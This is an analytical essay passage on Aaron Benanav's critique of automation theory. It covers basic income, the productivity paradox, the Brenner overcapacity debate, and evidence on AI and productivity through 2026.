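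A small UBI would be less likely to provoke a capital strike but would not change society much. Left-wing supporters want payments large enough for workers to refuse bad jobs and organise. Benanav doubts that anyone could win such payments without the powerful movements that the payments are supposed to create. He does not oppose a UBI outright. He told Neely-Cohen that it could be part of a wider change in how production is organised, and in *New Left Review* he describes it as perhaps the best people will get if their movements lose.

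Benanav may overstate the threat of a capital strike, though it is real. He complains that investors already spend their profits on share buybacks and dividends, or hoard them. If so, a threat to stop investing should be less frightening. The pandemic also partly tested the claim that strong movements have to come first. Governments sent out stimulus cheques and extended unemployment benefits, which The Nation describes as effectively one-off basic incomes, and workers gained bargaining power without first building a mass movement. But these were temporary emergency payments, so they show little about how investors would react to a permanent UBI.

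Benanav also objects that a UBI treats insecurity as a problem for individuals to solve by buying things. People also need public transport and clean water, which cash payments to individuals do not provide. This is a good argument against relying on a UBI, but it does not apply to Bastani, whose basic services are meant to supply such things collectively. In 2019 Benanav named Srnicek, Williams and Frase as supporters of a UBI, but not Bastani. The claim that only a UBI can prevent catastrophe therefore poorly describes Bastani's programme, which on this point resembles Benanav's own. Bastani would still have to explain how to pay for the services if investors resisted.

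### Full automation as a demand

Srnicek and Williams have another defence, which is that showing automation is slow does not refute a call for more of it. "We actually want automation," they said in a podcast quoted in P2P Foundation's *Inventing the Future*, explaining that they were advocating it, not worrying that it would happen.

Slow automation could even help their case. According to a summary in e-flux's *Why Automation Theorists Are Wrong*, Benanav argued in his *Dissent* essay "A World Without Work?" (2020) that a stagnant economy gives companies no incentive to invest in automating. Srnicek and Williams's remedy is to make labour more expensive. Benanav can answer that higher wages reduce profits, so firms might cancel their investments instead of buying robots. Which they choose probably depends on how well their products are selling.

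But *Inventing the Future* also forecasts that the latest wave of automation is "poised" to transform the labour market drastically. A reviewer in International Socialism, a Marxist journal, reports that Srnicek and Williams cited research suggesting that 47 to 80 per cent of jobs could be automated, and that they saw their demand as accelerating an existing tendency. If that tendency is weak, their goal may still be worth pursuing, but they need far more political power to reach it and lose some of the wealth that was supposed to pay for the basic income.

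### Who is supposed to change society

Benanav accuses the automation theorists of holding "largely technocratic fantasies" about social change. He argues that twentieth-century governments adopted major reforms only under massive pressure, such as the threat of communism. In "Necessity and Freedom," the last chapter of his book, he contrasts Marx with earlier utopians who relied on a wise lawgiver. Marx admired the Paris Commune of 1871, in which workers governed themselves through delegates they could recall at any time.

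The accusation is only partly fair to Srnicek and Williams. They do want the left to copy the Mont Pelerin Society, a network of free-market intellectuals who spent decades preparing ideas for governments to adopt. They criticise what they call "folk politics", the left's preference for small, local and spontaneous protest. But they also want a broad populist movement with a presence in unions, parties and the media, so they do not leave everything to administrators.

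Benanav is vague about how such a movement could win. The Nation's reviewer finds that he asks others where the power to challenge capital would come from but mostly avoids the question himself. Workers' Liberty complains that he suggests no transitional measures, such as nationalising the banks. In the New Statesman profile of January 2021, he said he expected a stronger left to emerge over the next decade but was not optimistic about its chances of success.

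### Post-scarcity without robots

Automation theorists often use *Star Trek* to illustrate a world without scarcity, where a machine called the replicator produces whatever people ask for. Benanav asks whether such a world is possible without replicators. To answer this, he starts from a society in which everyone lives with dignity and asks what technical changes it would need. This reverses the usual thought experiment, which assumes full automation and asks how society should adapt.

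Benanav uses "post-scarcity" to mean that everyone is guaranteed access to what they need to live, whether or not machines do all the work. Somebody still has to collect rubbish, wash dishes and look after children. Aristotle thought that without self-moving machines, citizens could be free only if slaves did the necessary work. In *Utopia* (1516), Thomas More imagined people sharing this work instead, so that each person had time for both work and leisure, although he kept some slavery. Étienne Cabet, a French communist of the 1840s, added machinery to shorten the work. The American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois later estimated that three to six hours of necessary labour per person would be enough.

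On this view, better machines increase everyone's free time, but a society can guarantee that people's needs are met before it has those machines. The argument is persuasive for rich countries, which already produce enough to feed and house everyone. It is harder to say how people would share the unpleasant jobs. Many people now do them because they need the money, so a society that guarantees everyone a living would need another way to fill them.

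Srnicek and Williams are closer to this than Benanav's criticism suggests, because their shorter working week would also share out the remaining work. The deeper disagreement in 2020 was about money and property. Benanav wrote that a post-scarcity society required people to replace private property and monetary exchange with planned cooperation, whereas people would still use money under a basic income.

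### Benanav's plan for democratic investment

By 2025 Benanav had accepted a role for both money and markets. In two *New Left Review* essays he proposed separate digital currencies, with credits for individuals to spend on consumption and points for firms to pay their costs. Firms could not turn leftover points into personal income or keep them for future investment. Elected boards of workers, consumers, other citizens and technical experts would decide which large projects to fund, using a public database of the projects' likely social and ecological effects. The plan even includes a basic income, which suggests that he objects less to basic income itself than to private control of investment.

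The technology critic Evgeny Morozov objected in *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, that Benanav treats technology as a neutral tool that better institutions can direct to better ends. Morozov argued that a chatbot already reflects its makers' commercial choices and that using it changes what people want and value, so no board can settle in advance which values AI should serve. In his 2026 reply, *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, also in The Ideas Letter, Benanav denied that technologies are mere tools or that his boards would fix values in advance. A school could try out existing AI tools without asking anyone, but if it wanted a custom system costing 20 to 30 million points, out of an education budget of 100 million, somebody would have to decide what to give up for it. This is a good answer about expensive projects, but it is weaker on Morozov's point about habits,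 because a cheap product can change how people live before any board has to vote on it.

Morozov responded in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board* that Benanav had misread him and that the plan lacked a political strategy. In *Beyond capitalism*, a report published in May 2026, Benanav proposes a strategy made up of successive major reforms, each of which would shift power and make the next one possible. The early reforms would have to happen while private investors still controlled most investment, so they would face the same threat of a capital strike that he raises as an objection to a basic income.

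## Faster machines or slower growth as the cause of weak demand for labour

Benanav and the automation theorists cite the same signs of weak demand for labour. Labour's share of national income has been falling for decades. Average pay has grown more slowly than labour productivity, and median pay more slowly still. After recessions, output recovers long before employment does. Benanav notes in New Left Review that these trends disturb even economists who reject the automation theory, such as David Autor and Robert Gordon.

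If faster machines were the cause of weak demand for labour, output per worker should be growing faster. In rich countries it has grown more slowly since the 1970s than it did in the 1950s and 1960s. The economist Robert Solow joked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and economists call this the productivity paradox. Benanav thinks the automation theorists have never taken it seriously enough.

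### Output growth minus productivity growth

His argument rests on an accounting identity, a statement that is true by definition. An industry's output equals the number of its workers multiplied by the output of each. It follows, very nearly, that

employment growth = output growth − productivity growth

If a carmaker's output grows by 3 per cent a year and its output per worker by 4 per cent, for instance, employment shrinks by 1 per cent. Benanav's main example is French manufacturing:

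| Period | Output growth per year | Productivity growth per year | Employment growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–73 | 5.9% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| 2001–17 | 0.9% | 2.7% | −1.8% |

(Benanav gives the last figure as −1.7 per cent, a rounding difference.)

Productivity growth fell by 2.5 percentage points between the two periods, which on its own would have left more jobs. But output growth fell by 5 percentage points, so factories shed workers. The automation theorists see factories making more goods with fewer people and conclude that machines must be improving faster than ever. Benanav replies that productivity growth only looks fast because output is hardly growing.

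The arithmetic is sound, and the French figures rule out a surge in manufacturing productivity, but an identity cannot show why output slowed. Productivity affects output, because better machinery lowers prices and cheaper goods sell in larger numbers. Benanav relies on this effect when he explains why, until the 1960s, factory employment grew fastest in the industries with the fastest technical progress. Slower technical progress may therefore be one reason output slowed. The influence can also run the other way, since a firm whose sales are flat has little reason to buy new equipment.

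Benanav also points to world manufacturing figures, since factories moving abroad could explain a slowdown in France but hardly one in the whole world. Output grew by 7.1 per cent a year in the 1950s and 1960s, 3.0 per cent between 1980 and 2007, and 1.6 per cent from the 2008 crisis to 2014, even with China's enormous expansion included. He disputes the view of many economists that deindustrialisation is a harmless stage countries reach as they grow rich, because it reached Latin America and southern Africa in the 1980s and 1990s at far lower incomes than in Europe.

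The United States appears to be an exception because its official statistics count a faster computer as if it were several slower ones. This helps produce the steady growth of about 3 per cent a year that they show for manufacturing productivity since 1950. Counted this way, productivity in computers and electronics rose by more than 10 per cent a year between 1987 and 2011, while growth in the rest of manufacturing fell to about 2 per cent. Output per hour across all American manufacturing was lower in 2017 than in 2010, even though industrial automation was supposed to be taking off in those years.

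Germany and Japan use about 60 per cent more robots per factory worker than the United States. Yet in 2017 manufacturing employed 17 per cent of workers in Germany and 15 per cent in Japan, compared with 8 per cent in the United States. Benanav's explanation is that robots help a country's firms win customers from foreign competitors. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the number of factory jobs has fallen by about a third from its peak in all three countries. Also, if German firms use robots to win orders from American factories, some of the jobs lost to those robots are in America.

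### Too many factories

Benanav follows his teacher Robert Brenner in blaming the slowdown on manufacturing overcapacity. After the Second World War the United States shared its technology with West Germany and Japan, whose firms could produce more cheaply. By the early 1970s imports had risen from under 7 per cent to 16 per cent of the American market for manufactured goods. The older firms had already paid for their factories, so they stayed in business and cut prices. Profits fell, then investment, then the growth of output. South Korea, Taiwan and China later built factories too, which added to the overcapacity. No other sector replaced manufacturing as the main source of growth, so the whole economy slowed with it. In France, growth in gross domestic product (GDP) fell from 5.1 per cent a year in 1950–73 to 1.2 per cent in 2001–17.

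In *La automatización y el futuro del trabajo*, an extract from his book published in Mexico, Benanav (2023) gives the rapid loss of American manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2010 as an example of technology as a secondary cause. This brings him closer to the automation theorists than his polemics suggest, since both sides can agree that those workers lost their jobs to machines. The two sides differ over why the rest of the economy did not offer those workers good new jobs.

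### Replies from the other side

Brynjolfsson and McAfee explain the missing surge in productivity by arguing that steady growth compounds, so automation could transform the economy without any rise in the growth rate. At 3 per cent a year, output per worker doubles in about 23 years, and each doubling adds more than the last. Benanav's correction for computers weakens this argument by lowering the rate to 2 per cent, at which doubling takes 35 years. A constant rate of productivity growth also cannot by itself explain why factory jobs multiplied in one period and disappeared in another, though Benanav does not press this point. Something else must have changed, and output is the obvious candidate.

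Automation theorists also point to the supply of cheap labour. If machines push people out of productive industries and into badly paid services, automation may itself cause average productivity to stagnate. Benanav agrees that more workers have ended up in such jobs. In France, productivity in services grew by only 0.6 per cent a year between 2001 and 2017. This argument can reconcile automation with weak productivity growth across the whole economy, but it does not explain why productivity growth also slowed inside manufacturing, where most of the robots are.

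The best direct evidence that robots reduce employment comes from *Robots and Jobs* (2020), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They compared American commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, by how exposed local industries were to advances in robotics after 1990. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. Such losses may not be visible in national averages. But the United States added only about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, so the effect was real but fairly small, much as one would expect if robots were a secondary cause of weak demand for labour.

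Several reviewers think Benanav neglects the technology itself. The reviewer for Workers' Liberty complains that he has "virtually nothing to say" about recent developments in automation and AI, and argues that nobody can use long-run economic trends to predict how a new technology will spread. Radical Philosophy's *Android paranoia*, a friendlier review, also notes that he argues more from economic conditions than from technical limits. This was reasonable for the years up to 2020, because the question was what had already happened to jobs, but it gave him much less basis for judging the effects of the technology when it changed.

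Jacobin's *Political Choices Undermined the Workers' Movement, Not Deindustrialization* (2023) argues that workers lost ground mainly because governments and employers set out to weaken their bargaining power, and less because of machines or slow growth.

### The quarrel over Brenner

The overcapacity theory also has critics on the left. The economist J. W. Mason objected that Brenner treats demand as a fixed quantity that producers must fight over. Benanav replied in *A Dissipating Glut* (2023) that the theory concerns markets that grow too slowly. If world incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, a country can raise its exports by 4 or 8 per cent a year only by taking customers from others. On this account, government spending still stimulates growth, but each round achieves less than the one before.

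Seth Ackerman made a broader attack that September in Jacobin's *Robert Brenner’s Unprofitable Theory of Global Stagnation* (2023), arguing that Brenner's theory has a contradiction at its centre. Brenner blames low profits on too much investment and stagnation on too little, but years of too little investment ought to have eliminated the surplus factories. Ackerman also argued that cheap manufactured goods should not reduce profits across the economy, because they lower costs for the firms that buy them.

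Ackerman also disputed the facts. In 70 countries with long records, income per person grew by an average of 2.53 per cent a year between 1973 and 2018, well below the 3.51 per cent of the post-war boom but above the average of about 2 per cent since 1870. He argued that the apparent fall in profit rates depends on doubtful estimates of how quickly buildings and machines wear out. When government researchers applied Canadian estimates to American data, the resulting profit rate nearly doubled between the late 1980s and the years after the pandemic.

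Joshua Rahtz defended Brenner in New Left Review's *Mapping Turbulence*, pointing out that a profit rate for the whole economy does not test a claim about manufacturing. That is fair, but it does not explain why trouble in manufacturing should hold back the rest of the economy.

Benanav revised his explanation of the slowdown in Jacobin's *We're All Stagnationists Now* (2023). He compared manufacturing to farming, which can have too many producers and too little investment at once because its share of the economy is shrinking. He now thinks overcapacity started the slowdown and the move from industry to services has prolonged it. Productivity grows by about 1 per cent a year or less in services, against 2 per cent or more in industry, because much service work means dealing with customers in person. As services expand, average productivity growth falls. His view is now close to that of mainstream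 economists who write about secular stagnation, a lasting decline in an economy's capacity to grow.

The new version is easier to defend as an account of slow growth, but it is less clear that it explains a shortage of jobs. Ackerman raised this difficulty in a radio debate with Benanav, which Contretemps transcribed as *Le capitalisme est-il en phase terminale ?*. Growth can slow because fewer people find work or because each worker's output rises more slowly. Ackerman said the second had happened, and that American employment was very high. Benanav's own identity supports Ackerman, because if a one-point fall in productivity growth lowers output growth by one point, employment growth does not change. French manufacturing lost jobs because output growth slowed by more than productivity growth did, but a shift towards services gives no reason to expect the same of a whole economy.

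Benanav answered that high employment might be temporary and was not typical of the previous forty years. He added that employers had responded to falling profits in the 1970s by attacking workers' living standards, which raised capital's share of income and made work less secure. This is plausible, but it makes political conflict part of the explanation, whereas in 2019 he had written that slower growth explained weak demand for labour "all by itself". Ackerman put more weight on central banks, which for decades deliberately kept unemployment unnecessarily high to control inflation.

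### Generative AI since 2025

Benanav became more specific about technology after chatbots became popular. In June 2025 he wrote that deep neural networks "fail at basic reasoning tasks" and struggle with anything far from their training data. He doubted that anyone would find a general fix. In 2026 he wrote in The Ideas Letter that AI agents, systems that plan and carry out complex tasks on their own, "are repeatedly announced but remain undelivered".

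Both claims are out of date, because AI agents now exist and do long and complex work, even if they still get things wrong. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported that publicly available models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, most of them in software. In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner described, in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, how AI agents had translated Bun, a widely used programming tool of about 535,000 lines, from one computer language into another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

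Benanav's separate economic claim has held up better. In the same 2025 preface, he argued that investors were counting on AI to do for services what machinery had done for industry, but that the gains had not yet appeared in the productivity figures. A very capable AI system can leave those figures largely unchanged if few firms use it or if people spend the time they save checking its work.

Carl Frey, whose 2013 estimate Benanav criticised, now makes the second point too. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), he describes a "verification tax". In one large study, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support staff by about 14 per cent, because their tasks were standardised and the answers easy to judge. In another, experienced programmers working on their own projects took 19 per cent longer with AI tools, partly because they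 had to review and correct the results. The programmers used tools from early 2025, so that result is weak evidence about present models. Frey's general point depends less on the age of the tools, since METR's longest tasks also have answers that people can readily check, while much legal and medical work does not.

### The productivity figures for 2025 and 2026

American labour productivity grew by about 1.5 per cent a year in the 2010s, roughly half its rate in the boom of 1995 to 2004 (Syverson 2026, *Understanding AI and Productivity*). Brynjolfsson believes another boom has begun. He holds that productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that the economy is entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve (reported in Ma 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). On a J-curve, firms first spend heavily on learning to use a new technology, which holds measured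 productivity down, and see the benefits later. The computer boom of the 1990s, which came years after Solow's joke, is a respectable precedent.

Brynjolfsson has bet Robert Gordon that American productivity growth will average more than 1.8 per cent a year from 2020 to 2029. In his newsletter *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, McAfee reports that Brynjolfsson is not yet claiming victory. McAfee also admits that his headline should have said "probably here".

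Other economists read the same period less hopefully. An Economist article, republished in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, put productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9 per cent, slightly below the long-run average, before the official figures were out. Output per hour also rises when firms work their staff and machines harder, as they tend to do when business is good. Frey cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes this effect and shows growth of only 0.2 per cent over the year to the end of 2025. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* similarly concludes that measured growth of roughly 2.5 per cent does not hold after such adjustments.

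Fortune (2026) reports that labour productivity has grown solidly, but total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently the economy uses labour and capital together, has barely grown since a surge after the pandemic. This may be because workers have more equipment but the economy has not become much better at using it. The same gap opened in the mid-1990s, at the start of the computer boom, so the current gap does not rule out larger gains later.

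In November 2026 the Harvard economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. He had earlier calculated that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90 per cent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. The later figure is much smaller largely because most of the money is spent on imports.

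Furman's reading supports Benanav for now, although the strongest AI models are too recent to have had much effect on national statistics. A productivity boom would count against his belief in lasting stagnation, but it may not cause the unemployment that Ford fears. American employment, adjusted for an ageing population, reached its highest level on record in April 2000, in the middle of the last productivity boom, because output was also growing quickly. However, the computers of that time mostly helped people find information and calculate, while AI increasingly does the writing and programming itself.
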